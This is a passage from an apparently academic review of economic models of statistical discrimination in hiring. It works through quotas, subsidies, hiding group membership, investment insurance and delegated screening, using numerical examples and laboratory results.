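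Researchers can instead estimate a full model of the labor market, as Moro did, and work out which equilibria were possible, but the answer then depends on whether the model is right. Dianat and colleagues add that prejudice and statistical discrimination may both affect real markets, which makes them hard to separate.

An experiment in a real market could in principle settle the question, but only if it were very large. If researchers persuaded one employer in 20 to lower its standard for purple candidates from 0.8 to 0.4, the return to investment would rise only from 0.32 to 0.328. At least half of all employers would have to lower their standard before investing became worthwhile for candidates with an investment cost of 0.4.

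Candidates would also have to learn about the change early enough to act on it, and acquiring the skills could take years. Researchers would need similar markets without the change for comparison. Laws that apply to nearly all employers at once, such as hiring quotas, come closest to such an experiment.

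## Quotas, concealed group labels and hiring rules that anticipate investment

An employer acting alone cannot escape the bad equilibrium, but a law can change every employer's decisions at once. The most direct law would require employers to hold both groups to the same standard. Coate and Loury point out that a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer saw, including interviews. They therefore study a quota that requires each employer to give the better job to equal shares of purple and green candidates.

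### When a quota equalizes skills and when it backfires

Employers can meet the quota by lowering the standard for purple candidates, raising it for green candidates, or both. Raising the green standard means turning away many good candidates if most candidates are green, so the smaller the purple group, the more employers rely on lowering its standard. The table shows our example of Coate and Loury's model with a quota added, starting from the equilibrium in which 20% of purple and 60% of green candidates are qualified.

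| | No quota | Quota, half of candidates are purple | Quota, 5% of candidates are purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple standard | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Green standard | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Purple return to investment | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Green return to investment | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Purple candidates who then invest | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Green candidates who then invest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

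With groups of equal size, the quota gives middle-cost candidates (0.4) in both groups enough reason to invest. Once employers notice, they set a standard of 0.4 for everyone. The quota then no longer constrains them, so the government could repeal it without effect.

In the example, if fewer than about 10% of candidates are purple, employers lower the purple standard so far that an unqualified purple candidate has a 55% chance of getting the job. Those in the middle still don't invest, but now because the job is too easy to get. Employers hire 63% of each group, but only 30% of their purple hires are qualified, compared with 79% of their green ones. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. Employers' low opinion of purple candidates remains correct, and if the government repealed the quota, the purple standard would return to 0.8.

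To find the general condition, we need the share of a group that employers hire at a standard *s*, once candidates have responded to it:

share hired = [1 − F_u(s)] + G(R) · [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

Here *R* is the return to investment at that standard and G(R) is the share who invest. Under a quota, the two groups' standards must give the same share hired. If a higher standard always reduces this share, only equal standards can do so, and both groups invest equally. But a higher standard can also persuade more candidates to invest, and this may increase the share hired. Differentiating shows that the share falls with the standard as long as

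f_u(s) / [f_u(s) − f_q(s)] > η(R)

at every standard below the one where the return peaks. The term η(c) is the rate at which c · G(c) rises with *c*, so it is large when many people invest or when a slightly higher return would persuade many more.

If costs are spread evenly from zero upward, η is twice the share who invest. The left side is always greater than 1, so the condition holds if no more than half of a group would ever invest. It also holds if no test result is more than twice as common among unqualified candidates as among qualified ones. Coate and Loury suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a quota will work if the test reveals little or if investing is unattractive to the average worker. The risk is therefore greatest for valuable jobs with accurate tests. They prove that if the share hired rises with the standard anywhere below the peak, patronizing equilibria exist for some payoffs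 when the disadvantaged group is small enough.

A quota can even widen the skill gap. In another of their examples, only qualified candidates can pass the test, only unqualified ones can fail, and either may get an unclear result. Suppose that employers give green candidates the benefit of the doubt and that a share *g* of them invest. With few purple candidates, employers meet the quota by also hiring a share *a* of the purple candidates who fail. If a share *p* of purple candidates are qualified, employers reject equal shares of both groups when

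(1 − p) · (1 − a) = 1 − g

Hiring candidates who fail reduces the purple return by the same share *a*. With evenly spread costs, this means that p = (1 − a) · g. Combining the two equations gives

p · (1 − p) = g · (1 − g)

so *p* is either *g* or 1 − *g*. If *g* is more than half, only the second outcome is stable. For example, 72% of green and 63% of purple candidates might be qualified before the quota. Afterward, the purple share would fall to 28%, and employers would hire 61% of the purple candidates who failed.

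These results depend on investment being all or nothing. Craig and Fryer cite a 1999 proof by Altonji and Blank that patronizing equilibria disappear if workers can choose how much to invest.

### Quotas when employers choose how closely to look

Fosgerau and colleagues are more optimistic because, in their model of costly screening, a quota for a disadvantaged group can increase both screening and investment by destabilizing the least active equilibrium.

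In our example where information costs 0.5 per bit, employers who think that 20% of purple candidates are qualified examine none of them and hire none. Suppose a law now makes each employer hire at least 30% of its purple candidates. Since employers have to hire some, finding out which ones are qualified becomes worthwhile. They buy 0.18 bits of information about each candidate and hire 78% of the qualified ones and 18% of the others. Purple candidates' return on investing in skills rises from zero to 0.60, those in the middle invest, and employers soon want to hire two thirds of the group even without the law.

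A 30% minimum would also work with the free test in Coate and Loury's model, where it would lower the purple standard to 0.55 and raise the return to 0.49. Full parity could fail in the screening model too. If purple candidates were very few, parity would require employers to hire about 67% of them at once. Employers would then hire 59% of the unqualified ones, and the return would be 0.37, too low for those in the middle to invest. So in these examples, the size of the quota matters more than whether screening is costly.

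### A quota for a single promotion

In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, Echenique and Li model a green and a purple worker competing for one promotion. They prove in their third theorem that a quota requiring each worker to have an equal chance of promotion on average eliminates the discriminatory equilibrium, keeps the impartial ones and creates no new ones.

The quota works like a subsidy for promoting the purple worker. The table uses our earlier example, in which 80% of workers who invest are productive, compared with 60% of those who don't, and the attention cost is 0.3. The employer expects only the green worker to invest.

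| | No quota | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Green's chance of promotion if green is better | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Green's chance if they tie | 74.4% | 35.3% |
| Green's chance if purple is better | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Green's gain from investing | 9.8 points | 8.7 points |
| Purple's gain from investing | 6.5 points | 10.7 points |

To equalize the workers' chances, the employer has to favor the purple worker in ties. The purple worker then gains a lot when investing turns a defeat into a tie, which it often can because the green rival is usually productive. The purple worker now gains more from investing than the green worker does, so it can't be worthwhile for only the green worker to invest.

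But removing discrimination doesn't always increase skills. If assessing workers takes so much attention that neither would invest under equal treatment, then neither invests under the quota.

The models disagree partly because they assume different numbers of jobs. In Coate and Loury's model, employers can give the job to any number of candidates, so an unqualified purple candidate may be likely to get it however good the others are. In the promotion contest, the purple worker wins ties under the quota but still loses almost every time the green worker is better, so skill remains valuable. The groups are also the same size in the contest, with one worker from each, and Coate and Loury's quota succeeds in our example when group sizes are equal. A quota therefore seems riskiest where good jobs are plentiful, the group it is meant to help is small and the law demands full parity immediately.

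### Bonuses for employers and for workers

Governments could also pay employers a bonus for each purple worker they hire. Coate and Loury show that this has the same weakness as a quota. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 lowers the standard for purple workers from 0.8 to 0.57, and those in the middle invest. But once employers see the improvement, they lower the standard to 0.18, and the next generation stops investing. The bonus would work only if the government withdrew it in time.

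Coate and Loury prefer a bonus for purple workers who get the job, which makes investing more attractive at any standard. A bonus worth 30% of the job's value raises the purple return from 0.32 to 0.42. Those in the middle then invest, employers lower the standard to 0.4, and the government can phase out the bonus. The bonus would achieve nothing if employers hired no purple workers at all, because nobody would receive it. In that case, Coate and Loury think a quota may be the only way to make progress.

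### What happens in the laboratory

Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with affirmative action*, tested Coate and Loury's predictions with human workers and computerized firms. They easily reproduced most features of the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but behavior diverged from the theory where it predicted a patronizing equilibrium. According to Dianat and colleagues, workers invested more than the theory predicted. Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013) used a similar design and found that workers invested significantly more after a quota ended than while it was in force, which fits Coate and Loury's argument that easy access to jobs weakens the incentive to invest.

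In the experiment by Dianat and colleagues, a gap between purple and green workers remained after purple workers' costs had fallen to the level of green workers'. Firms then received a subsidy for each purple worker they hired. The small subsidy of 200 tokens lowered the minimum chance of investment needed for hiring to pay off from two thirds to one half, and the large one of 900 tokens made hiring pay off however low that chance was.

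| | Small subsidy, 10 rounds | Large subsidy, 10 rounds | Small subsidy, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple workers who invested before | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| During the subsidy | 65% | 69% | 88% |
| After it ended | 48% | 59% | 67% |
| Purple workers hired before | 52% | 54% | 63% |
| During the subsidy | 70% | 86% | 85% |
| After it ended | 42% | 52% | 63% |
| Green workers hired before | 89% | 90% | 83% |
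| During the subsidy | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| After it ended | 72% | 78% | 71% |

While the subsidies lasted, they nearly eliminated discrimination against purple workers, but afterward purple workers were no more likely to be hired than before. The hiring gap ended up somewhat smaller, but only because firms hired fewer green workers.

Dianat and colleagues conclude that longer policies have somewhat more lasting effects, because the gaps were smallest after the 20-round subsidy. The evidence is weak. The sessions with this subsidy already had the smallest gaps before it began, and purple workers invested less after the subsidy than before it.

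Firms' beliefs help explain why the gains disappeared. Judging by the beliefs they reported during the subsidy, firms would have hired purple workers without it in only 42% of cases with the small 10-round subsidy and 47% with the large one, compared with 67% with the 20-round subsidy. With the small 10-round subsidy, 65% of purple workers invested, just under the two thirds needed to make hiring them worthwhile, so many firms had good reason to stop. With the 20-round subsidy, 88% invested, and firms would have earned more by continuing to hire them.

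This experiment could not produce a patronizing equilibrium, because a worker who was certain to get the job still gained 200 tokens by investing. In Coate and Loury's model, such a worker gains nothing. The experiment therefore tests whether the effects of a temporary policy last. Because its rounds were short, it may understate the effect of years of experience. Dianat and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Miller found some lasting benefits from temporary affirmative action and attributed them to improvements in employers' hiring practices.

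### Hiding group membership

Employers can't hold groups to different standards if they don't know who belongs to which group. In our example of Coate and Loury's model, suppose half of the candidates are purple and employers can no longer see color. They know that 40% of all candidates are qualified, so they set a standard of 0.6 for everyone. The return on investing is then 0.48, so candidates in the middle of both groups invest and the gap closes. This would work even if only 5% of candidates were purple, a case in which a parity quota would fail. But if more than about 81% were purple, the common standard would be so strict that green candidates in the middle would also stop investing.

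Unlike the identical groups in this example, the groups in Patty and Penn's *Ban The Box?* (2022) differ in how many members have the opportunity to acquire skills. The title refers to laws and company policies that stop employers from asking about criminal records, at least early in the hiring process. Patty and Penn also assume that each group reaches the best equilibrium available to it, so hiding the information can't help merely by moving a group out of a worse equilibrium.

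They find that it can help both employers and workers, hurt both, or help either at the other's expense. To see how both can benefit, suppose that 60% of people without a record and 30% of people with one can acquire a skill at a cost of 0.6 times the value of the job. Qualified candidates pass a test half the time, unqualified ones fail it three quarters of the time, and all other results are unclear. If employers gain as much from a qualified hire as they lose from an unqualified one, they will hire candidates with unclear results only if at least a third of the group is qualified.

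If employers can see records, they hire candidates with a record only if those candidates pass. Investing raises these candidates' chances of being hired by only 50 percentage points, which isn't worth the cost, so none of them invest. Candidates without a record get the benefit of the doubt. Investing raises their chances by 75 points, so those who can acquire the skill do. If employers can't see records and the two groups are equally large, up to 45% of all candidates could be qualified, so employers give everyone the benefit of the doubt. Candidates with a record then also invest if they can acquire the skill. Employers' average profit per candidate rises from 0.25 to 0.31, and candidates without a record lose nothing.

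Employers could have earned this profit without hiding records, by promising to give people with a record the benefit of the doubt after an unclear result. But such a candidate would have only a 46% chance of being qualified, so employers would be tempted to break their promise. Hiding records removes that temptation, but it does harm if people with a record are more than about 89% of candidates, because employers then refuse everyone the benefit of the doubt and nobody invests.

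Patty and Penn show that when the test is very precise, hiding records always hurts employers. Hiding them helps the disadvantaged group if enough people overall have the opportunity to acquire skills, and hurts it otherwise. Employers may also guess at hidden records, and Patty and Penn cite a 2020 study by Doleac and Hansen as evidence that statistical discrimination occurs when employers can't ask about them.

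### Insuring the investment

Hiding applicants' color can't help people who don't apply. Quotas face a similar problem in Craig and Fryer's model, where firms must also invest in making their workplaces suitable. If firms must make offers to both groups at the same rate, their incentive to adapt their workplaces can fall so far that minority workers stop investing in skills altogether. Quotas for actual employment can make firms so eager to recruit minority workers that skills matter too little.

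Craig and Fryer propose *investment insurance* instead. The government sees a less accurate version of the employer's information and offers to hire any rejected worker it believes is qualified. It gives firms a similar assurance that they will benefit from adapting their workplaces.

We can add the workers' half of the policy to our example of Coate and Loury's model. For simplicity, we assume that the government sees the same test results as employers and promises an equally good job to any purple candidate who scores at least 0.6. Employers still require 0.8, but the return to investment is now 0.48, so 60% of purple candidates invest. The government has to hire about 22% of the first generation of purple candidates, and 78% of these workers are qualified. Once employers learn that more purple candidates now invest, they lower their standard to 0.4 and hire everyone covered by the government's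 promise, which then costs the government nothing.

Unlike with a quota, the government chooses the guarantee's standard, so the standard need not become too lenient. Craig and Fryer prove that in their model, some policy of this kind always leads to full equality at least as fast as any alternative and never harms minority workers. The proof assumes that the government can judge both candidates and workplaces reasonably well. Workers and firms must also trust the promise before they invest, which may be hard for groups that have learned to expect exclusion.

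### Employers who anticipate how candidates will respond

Employers in Coate and Loury's model take the share of qualified candidates as given. In *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024) compare these employers with one in the same model that chooses its hiring rule knowing how candidates will respond. They show that, under certain conditions on wages and payoffs, such an employer earns more, more workers become skilled, and the groups can become more equal.

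This helps purple candidates in the bad equilibrium. An employer whose standard determined their return would choose a standard of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the candidates' average payoff after investment costs would rise from 0.10 to 0.49. But a group already doing well can lose. Suppose the job is worth 1.5 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| | Employer that only reacts | Employer that anticipates investment |
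|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Candidates who invest | 67% | 74% |
| Employer's profit per candidate | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Average candidate's payoff | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The employer becomes stricter because this makes more people invest in skills. The employer gains from those skills, while workers pay to acquire them and find the job harder to get. In their analysis of Coate and Loury's model, Somerstep and colleagues measure workers' welfare by the share who are skilled, which does not count these losses. When they simulated a more complex labor market, they found that employers who anticipated workers' investment reduced workers' total welfare, and that differences between groups could remain.

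The employer must also be able to commit to its hiring standard. Once 74% of candidates have invested, it would earn more by lowering the standard to 0.26, and candidates who expected this would invest less. A published rule or a fixed algorithm could make the commitment credible, as long as candidates know about it before they decide whether to invest.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* uses the same power over investment to reconcile different definitions of fairness. Fairness might mean equal hiring rates across groups, equal chances for equally qualified candidates, or hires who are equally likely to be qualified. When the share of qualified members differs between groups, a hiring rule generally cannot satisfy even two of these definitions. Somerstep and colleagues show that an employer with enough flexibility can steer the groups toward equal qualifications, after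 which all three are compatible. In our example, a standard of 0.4 for everyone eventually satisfies all three, while the patronizing quota equalizes only hiring rates. Their analysis covers the long run and does not consider what happens to workers before then.

### Rules that aim for accuracy

A hiring rule that anticipates candidates' responses can also do harm if it has the wrong goal. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study an algorithm that decides whom to reward and accounts for how people will adjust their behavior in response. They find that an algorithm designed to make as few mistakes as possible may discourage people in one group from doing what it is supposed to detect, while encouraging people in another group to do it.

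In our example of Coate and Loury's model, 60% of candidates invest when the standard is 0.4, and the employer classifies 76% of all candidates correctly. When the standard is 0.8, only 20% invest, but the employer classifies 84% correctly, because a group is easier to classify when few of its members are qualified. An algorithm that maximized accuracy would therefore select the bad equilibrium, at 0.8, although the employer earns far more in the good one. The algorithm could be almost perfectly accurate if it hired only candidates with the very lowest results. Even those who could invest for free would then avoid doing so, and it would reject nearly everyone, almost always correctly.

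Penn and Patty prove that some other goals, such as requiring that a minimum share of the people rewarded deserve the reward, prevent such perverse rules. An employer that cares about profit already has a reason to want skilled candidates, but a software supplier that employers judge by its accuracy may have no such reason.

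## Giving the gathering of information to someone other than the employer

The policies in the last section change whom employers hire or what candidates gain from a job. Another approach is to have someone else examine the candidates while the employer still makes the hiring decision. In *Strategic Attribute Learning*, Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025) study this separation as a way to restrain a decision-maker who favors one group.

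### An advisor who chooses what a politician learns

In their model, a politician sets a single policy for two groups. Each group has an ideal policy, which nobody knows in advance, and the group's loss is the square of the distance between that ideal and the actual policy. The two ideals are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the groups are identical at the start. The politician gives group 1's loss a weight of (1 + δ)/2 and group 2's a weight of (1 − δ)/2, where δ measures favoritism on a scale from 0 to 1.

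Whoever does the testing can divide one unit of testing between the two groups in any proportion. Allocating an amount τ to a group reduces the variance of its ideal policy from 1 to 1/(1 + τ). Everyone sees the results, and the politician then sets the policy at the weighted average of the two estimated ideals.

A politician who also controls the testing tests only the favored group, group 1, whenever δ is at least a third. When δ is 0.5, for example, the weights on groups 1 and 2 are 3/4 and 1/4, and testing group 2 becomes worthwhile only after group 1 has received two full tests. The budget covers only one, so group 2 gets none.

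An advisor in charge of the testing has to consider how the politician will use the results. Suppose that when a group's ideal turns out to be one unit higher than expected, the advisor would like to raise the policy by *a*, but the politician will raise it by *d*. Without the information, the policy is off by *a* from the advisor's point of view, and with it the policy is off by *a* − *d*. Since losses are squared, the information is worth

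a² − (a − d)² = 2ad − d²

Benkert and colleagues prove that the advisor divides the tests as a sole decision-maker would if they gave each group a weight of √(2ad − d²), or zero if 2ad − d² is negative. If the advisor and the politician agree, the weight is *a*. The more they disagree, the less the advisor wants to learn. If the politician would react at least twice as strongly as the advisor would like, the advisor prefers not to test that group at all.

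### Welfare and equality

An impartial advisor weights the groups equally, so *a* is 1/2 for both. When δ is 0.5, the politician overreacts to news about group 1 and underreacts to news about group 2. The value of information is 3/16 for both groups, so the advisor splits the tests equally, as they would at any level of favoritism.

Splitting the budget equally does not equalize the outcome, because the politician still gives more weight to what the tests reveal about group 1. Equal losses require about 0.18 of the budget for group 1 and 0.82 for group 2. The advisor who chooses this split has a *partiality* of about 0.13, which means the advisor puts a weight of roughly 0.44 on group 1 and 0.56 on group 2.

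| | Politician does the testing | Impartial advisor | Equalizing advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests spent on group 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Tests spent on group 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Group 1's expected loss | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Group 2's expected loss | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Total loss | 1.81 | 1.75 | 1.77 |

If nobody tested anything, each group would lose 1. When the politician does the testing, group 2 loses more than that because the policy changes to suit group 1. Even the impartial advisor doesn't quite remove this harm. Without favoritism, each group would lose only 0.83, so no advisor fully undoes the politician's bias.

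The impartial advisor achieves the lowest total loss, and the equalizing advisor achieves equality. Advisors who fall between these two form what Benkert and colleagues call a welfare–inequality frontier, along which less inequality means a higher total loss. Every advisor on the frontier produces a lower total loss and less inequality than a politician who controls the testing.

A slightly more partial advisor, at about 0.17, would overshoot by spending the whole budget on group 2, which brings the total loss back to 1.81. As the politician's favoritism δ increases, the right amount of partiality rises to a peak of about 0.13 when δ is 0.44, then falls to 0.04 when δ is 0.9. By then, equality mostly means that the politician learns little worth using, and each group loses 0.98, almost as much as with no tests.

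Someone other than the politician would have to appoint these advisors, because both increase the loss as measured by the politician's own weights. That loss is 0.72 without an advisor, 0.79 with the impartial one and 0.89 with the equalizing one.

Nobody in this model invests in skills. The groups' ideals are fixed, and the politician favors one group out of preference, not because of a low opinion of the other. The model shows that separation can limit the harm from a known bias, but we can't tell from it alone whether separation would break the loop in hiring, because that depends on how candidates change their investment in skills in response.

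### Separation in the hiring example

In our example of Coate and Loury's model, employers correctly believe that 20% of purple candidates are qualified, and the middle 40% don't invest because their cost is 0.4 and their return only 0.32. If an outside agency runs the usual test and passes on the results, employers still start from a belief of 20%, so they still require a result of 0.8. The return is therefore still 0.32, and the middle 40% still don't invest.

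The agency has to tell employers something they wouldn't otherwise have known. Suppose it gives one in five purple candidates, chosen at random, the full check that shows for certain who is qualified. As when employers did the checking, this raises the purple return from 0.32 to 0.456, so the middle 40% invest and 60% of the group becomes qualified. Out of 1,000 purple candidates, the agency checks 200 and finds 120 qualified, where employers expected 40. Once employers accept that the true share is 60%, they lower the standard to 0.4. A check on a purple candidate is then worth 0.24 to them, more than its cost of 0.2, so they will pay for the checks themselves and the agency can stop checking.

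Checking about 12% of purple candidates would be enough to raise the return to 0.4. The extra information doesn't have to be conclusive. If the agency gave every purple candidate a second, independent round of the ordinary test, employers who still believed that 20% were qualified would hire 60% of the qualified candidates and 4% of the others, and the return would be 0.55.

The random checks also help if the employers' belief is mistaken, because, unlike records of past hires, they cover people employers would have turned away. If 60% of purple candidates were already qualified, the agency's first results would show it.

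But separation matters here only because the agency runs checks that employers would not. At a belief of 20%, a check is worth 0.16 to an employer and costs 0.2, so employers would not buy checks on purple candidates from an agency that sold them at cost. With a subsidy of slightly more than 0.04 per check, employers would do the checking themselves, which would achieve the same as a publicly funded agency.

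Employers as a group could afford to pay for the checks, which cost 0.04 per candidate. In the first cohort that responds, they earn about 0.28 per purple candidate, up from 0.04, even if they haven't yet lowered the standard for candidates the agency didn't check. As before, though, each employer would prefer to let the others pay.

### Leaving too early

Candidates have to know about the checks before they decide whether to invest in skills. If the agency starts without warning, it will find that only 20% of the first cohort is qualified, which will seem to confirm what employers believed. If the agency stopped checking then, it would have achieved nothing.

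It could also leave after candidates have responded but before employers have changed their minds. Employers' belief has to pass the tipping point of 27.6% first. At that point, the ordinary test alone gives the middle 40% enough reason to invest, and employers begin to find checks worthwhile. These two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers in the example.

Suppose that employers judge the group by the average of its last ten cohorts. Such slow learning is plausible, since firms' beliefs also lagged behind workers' behavior in the experiment by Dianat and colleagues.

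| Cohort | Agency leaves after one cohort: belief | Return | Share who invest | Agency leaves after two cohorts: belief | Return | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.46 | 60% | 20% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Second | 24% | 0.36 | 20% | 24% | 0.49 | 60% |
| Third | 24% | 0.36 | 20% | 28% | 0.52 | 60% |

If the agency leaves after one cohort, the second cohort faces a standard of 0.76 and no checks, so candidates in the middle stop investing. Employers' slightly better opinion lasts until the good cohort drops out of their records, and then their belief returns to 20%. If the agency stays for one more cohort, employers' belief passes the tipping point, they take over the checks, and the improvement continues without outside help.

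### Whom the agency should check

An agency with a limited budget faces the same choice as the advisor in the model by Benkert and colleagues. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the agency can check one in ten of all candidates. If it wanted to raise employers' profits right away, it would check only green candidates, because checking one is worth 0.24, compared with 0.16 for a purple candidate. If it split the checks equally, it would check 10% of each group, and purple candidates' return on investing would be 0.388, slightly too low to move the group out of the bad equilibrium. If it checked only purple candidates, it would reach 20% of them, which would be enough. Green candidates would keep investing without any checks, since their return is 0.48.

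Impartial testing can therefore fail in the hiring example where partial testing succeeds. Partial testing works there by pushing one group past a tipping point, after which it can stop. In the policy model, it compensates for the politician's unequal use of the results and has to continue as long as the politician stays biased.

Benkert and colleagues also assume that learning about one group reveals nothing about the other, and they note that their theorem generally fails without this independence. In hiring, though, much of the benefit comes from learning about some candidates by checking others. The checks on 200 purple candidates change what employers think of the other 800.

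### When the cost of information doesn't depend on beliefs

Separating information gathering from hiring might also change the cost of information. In *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, where workers compete for a single promotion, the cost of attention depends on what the employer expects to find. In an appendix, the cost is instead calculated as if the workers came from a fixed reference population, whatever the employer believes. If each worker is equally likely to be the better one in that population, discriminatory equilibria disappear.

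We can see why in our first example of the contest, where 80% of workers who invest are productive, compared with 60% of those who don't, and attention costs 0.3. Suppose the reference population consists of workers who invested. If the employer expects only the green worker to invest, it still leans slightly toward that worker, who wins 54% of ties. But under the employer's best rule, turning a defeat into a tie now raises a worker's chance of promotion by about 45 percentage points, and so does turning a tie into a win, so the gain from being productive doesn't depend on how good the rival is. Both workers gain 9.1 points by investing, whereas under the original cost the green worker gained 9.8 and the purple worker 6.5. If investing costs 7% of the promotion's value, the purple worker now invests too, and the employer's expectation is wrong.

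An outside examiner who gives everyone the same exam for the same fee might have costs of this kind, but the model doesn't include one. The result also depends on the details. In our hiring example, the full check costs 0.2 whatever employers believe, but discrimination survives because beliefs still determine what a check is worth.

The appendix proves a similar result for full checks in the promotion contest, where discrimination can exist but is never the employer's most profitable equilibrium. The employer never needs to check both workers, because it can check one, promote that worker if productive, and otherwise promote the other. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and investing costs 7% of the promotion's value. If the employer always checks the green worker, investing raises that worker's chance of promotion by 20 percentage points. The purple worker gets the promotion only when the green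 worker fails the check, and so gains nothing by investing. This discrimination sustains itself, and the employer earns 0.82. If the employer instead chose at random whom to check, investing would raise each worker's chance by 10 points, both would invest, and the employer would earn 0.86.

### Announcing the examination in advance

An outside examiner with published procedures would also let candidates know how closely they will be examined. In the main version of the promotion contest, workers can only guess. In another appendix to *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, the employer can commit to an examination before workers decide whether to invest, which makes discrimination easier to sustain. If examining workers is easy enough that both would invest anyway, commitment changes nothing. If it is harder, the employer will announce an examination that favors one worker. If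 it is very hard, the employer may do so even where discrimination would be impossible without commitment.

The claim about very high costs holds in our second example, where investing raises the chance of being productive from 75% to 80% and costs 2% of the promotion's value. Without commitment, discrimination is impossible once attention costs more than about 0.5, but with commitment it becomes the employer's best choice again at a cost of about 1.18. The employer then announces a rule under which the green worker wins 68% of ties, and only that worker invests. This earns the employer 0.790, only slightly more than the 0.789 it would earn by motivating both workers or neither.

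At an attention cost of 0.48, commitment has the opposite effect. Without it, equal treatment gives each worker a return of 1.95 points, just short of the 2 points needed for them to invest, so the employer does best by discriminating and earns 0.855. With commitment, the employer only has to promise to look at both workers slightly more closely. If it promotes the better worker 90% of the time instead of 89%, each worker's return rises to 2 points, both invest and the employer earns 0.871.

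The employer would not have to favor one worker to motivate both at such costs, contrary to what the appendix says. If a rule favors one of two identical workers and still motivates both, the employer could average it with its mirror image, which favors the other worker. The resulting rule treats the workers alike, still motivates both, selects equally good people and takes no more attention. Commitment therefore helps discrimination only where motivating both workers isn't worth the attention it takes.

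The paper also notes that many places ban openly discriminatory rules. This gives an employer who wants to discriminate a reason to announce no rule and rely on subjective assessments, which such bans don't cover.

### Choosing someone to do the examining

The outsider has so far done whatever the example required, but real examiners have their own opinions and may not want to make much effort. Economists call this problem *delegated expertise*. A chapter that Ilinov wrote with three coauthors for his dissertation, *Essays on Endogenous Information Acquisition in Economics* (2023), studies a principal who shares an agent's goals but not necessarily the agent's beliefs, and who leaves the effort of learning to the agent. A principal who leans toward one option does best with an agent who leans the same way, but less strongly. Such an agent is less certain of the answer than one who fully agrees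 with the principal and so learns more, and the extra learning outweighs the disagreement. The result holds whether the agent or the principal makes the final decision.

In our example, employers choose how closely to examine candidates, and information costs 0.5 per bit. An employer who believes that 20% of purple candidates are qualified examines none of them, and a screener with the same belief wouldn't either. The employer's best choice is a screener who believes that a third of them are qualified. This screener examines everyone and recommends 53% of the qualified candidates and 7% of the others. Even if the employer's estimate of 20% is right, two thirds of the recommended candidates are qualified, so the employer follows the recommendations and earns 0.053 per candidate instead of nothing.

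The return to investment rises from zero to 0.47, and the middle 40% invest. A pessimistic employer could thus end the discrimination unintentionally by choosing the screener who serves it best. However, the screener's effort costs about 0.1 per candidate, nearly twice what the employer initially gains, so an employer who had to pay for all of it would not hire a screener.

An examiner who cares less than the employer about the outcome can also be a problem. Benkert and colleagues apply their theorem to a manager who relies on an analyst. Suppose the manager gives two things a weight of 1 each in a decision, and the analyst gives them 0.45 each. The manager would react more than twice as strongly as the analyst would like, so the analyst gathers no information. An analyst biased toward the second thing, with weights of 0.25 and 0.65, would at least investigate that one, which leaves the manager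 better off. If the analyst's weights averaged more than half of the manager's, bias would only harm the manager.

### Screeners who can reject candidates

Many organizations let the first screener reject candidates instead of just reporting on them. *The Timing of Preference and Prejudice in Sequential Hiring Games* (Waddell and Lee, 2014) models two screeners who see independent signals of a candidate's productivity. The first can reject the candidate or pass them on to the second, who can reject or hire them. Either screener may personally like or dislike hiring members of some group.

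The table uses the numbers from their illustrations. Half of the candidates are productive, and each screener gains 2 from a productive hire and loses 2 from an unproductive one. Dislike counts as losing another 0.5, and strong favor as gaining another 1.8. The second screener doesn't foresee how the first will react.

| | Productive candidates hired | Unproductive candidates hired |
|---|---|---|
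| Neither screener is biased | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| The second screener dislikes the group | 85.7% | 8.7% |
| The first screener dislikes the group | 84.4% | 7.6% |
| The second screener strongly favors the group | 86.0% | 15.2% |

If the second screener dislikes a group, an unbiased first screener partly offsets this by sending through more of its members. So candidates who will face prejudice at one stage or the other are better off facing it at the second. But the first screener can't make the second hire anyone, and if the second's dislike is strong enough, nobody from the group gets the job.

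Favoritism by the second screener can also backfire. The first screener expects the second to hire almost anyone from the favored group, so it sets a higher standard for that group's members. Productive members then have a slightly lower chance of being hired than they would without favoritism, while unproductive members have a higher one. If being hired depended on a skill that members had to acquire, acquiring it would raise their chance by about 71 percentage points, compared with about 78 without favoritism.

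Waddell and Lee find that when the second screener dislikes the group and anticipates how the first will behave, the first sets a higher standard for the group's members, to persuade the second that those who pass are worth hiring. An unbiased first screener may therefore look prejudiced.

An outside agency that only reports what it finds avoids these problems because it can't turn anyone away. But it also can't protect employers from their own favoritism.

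### Handing over the selection itself

An employer can go further and let someone else choose whom to hire. Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *Centralization vs Decentralization in Hiring and Admissions*, model professors who can accept doctoral students chosen by a central committee or pay to review applications themselves. The committee looks only at test scores, while professors care about both a student's ability and fit with their research.

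Professors do best to leave either everything or nothing to the committee, depending on which method gives them better students on average. If the two methods are equally good, any mixture works just as well. Caring more about fit doesn't always make professors less inclined to use the committee.

Fish and colleagues use a review cost of 0.3 and let ability vary twice as much as fit. Suppose, with these numbers, that the committee admits anyone who scores at least 1, where the average is 0. A professor who cares only about ability finds better students by choosing alone, with an average value of 2.4 compared with the committee's 2.2. A professor who cares equally about ability and fit does slightly better with the committee, getting 1.10 rather than 1.04. Few students are outstanding in both respects, so this professor gains less from searching and settles for a lower standard. A professor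 who cares only about fit should again choose alone, because the committee ignores fit.

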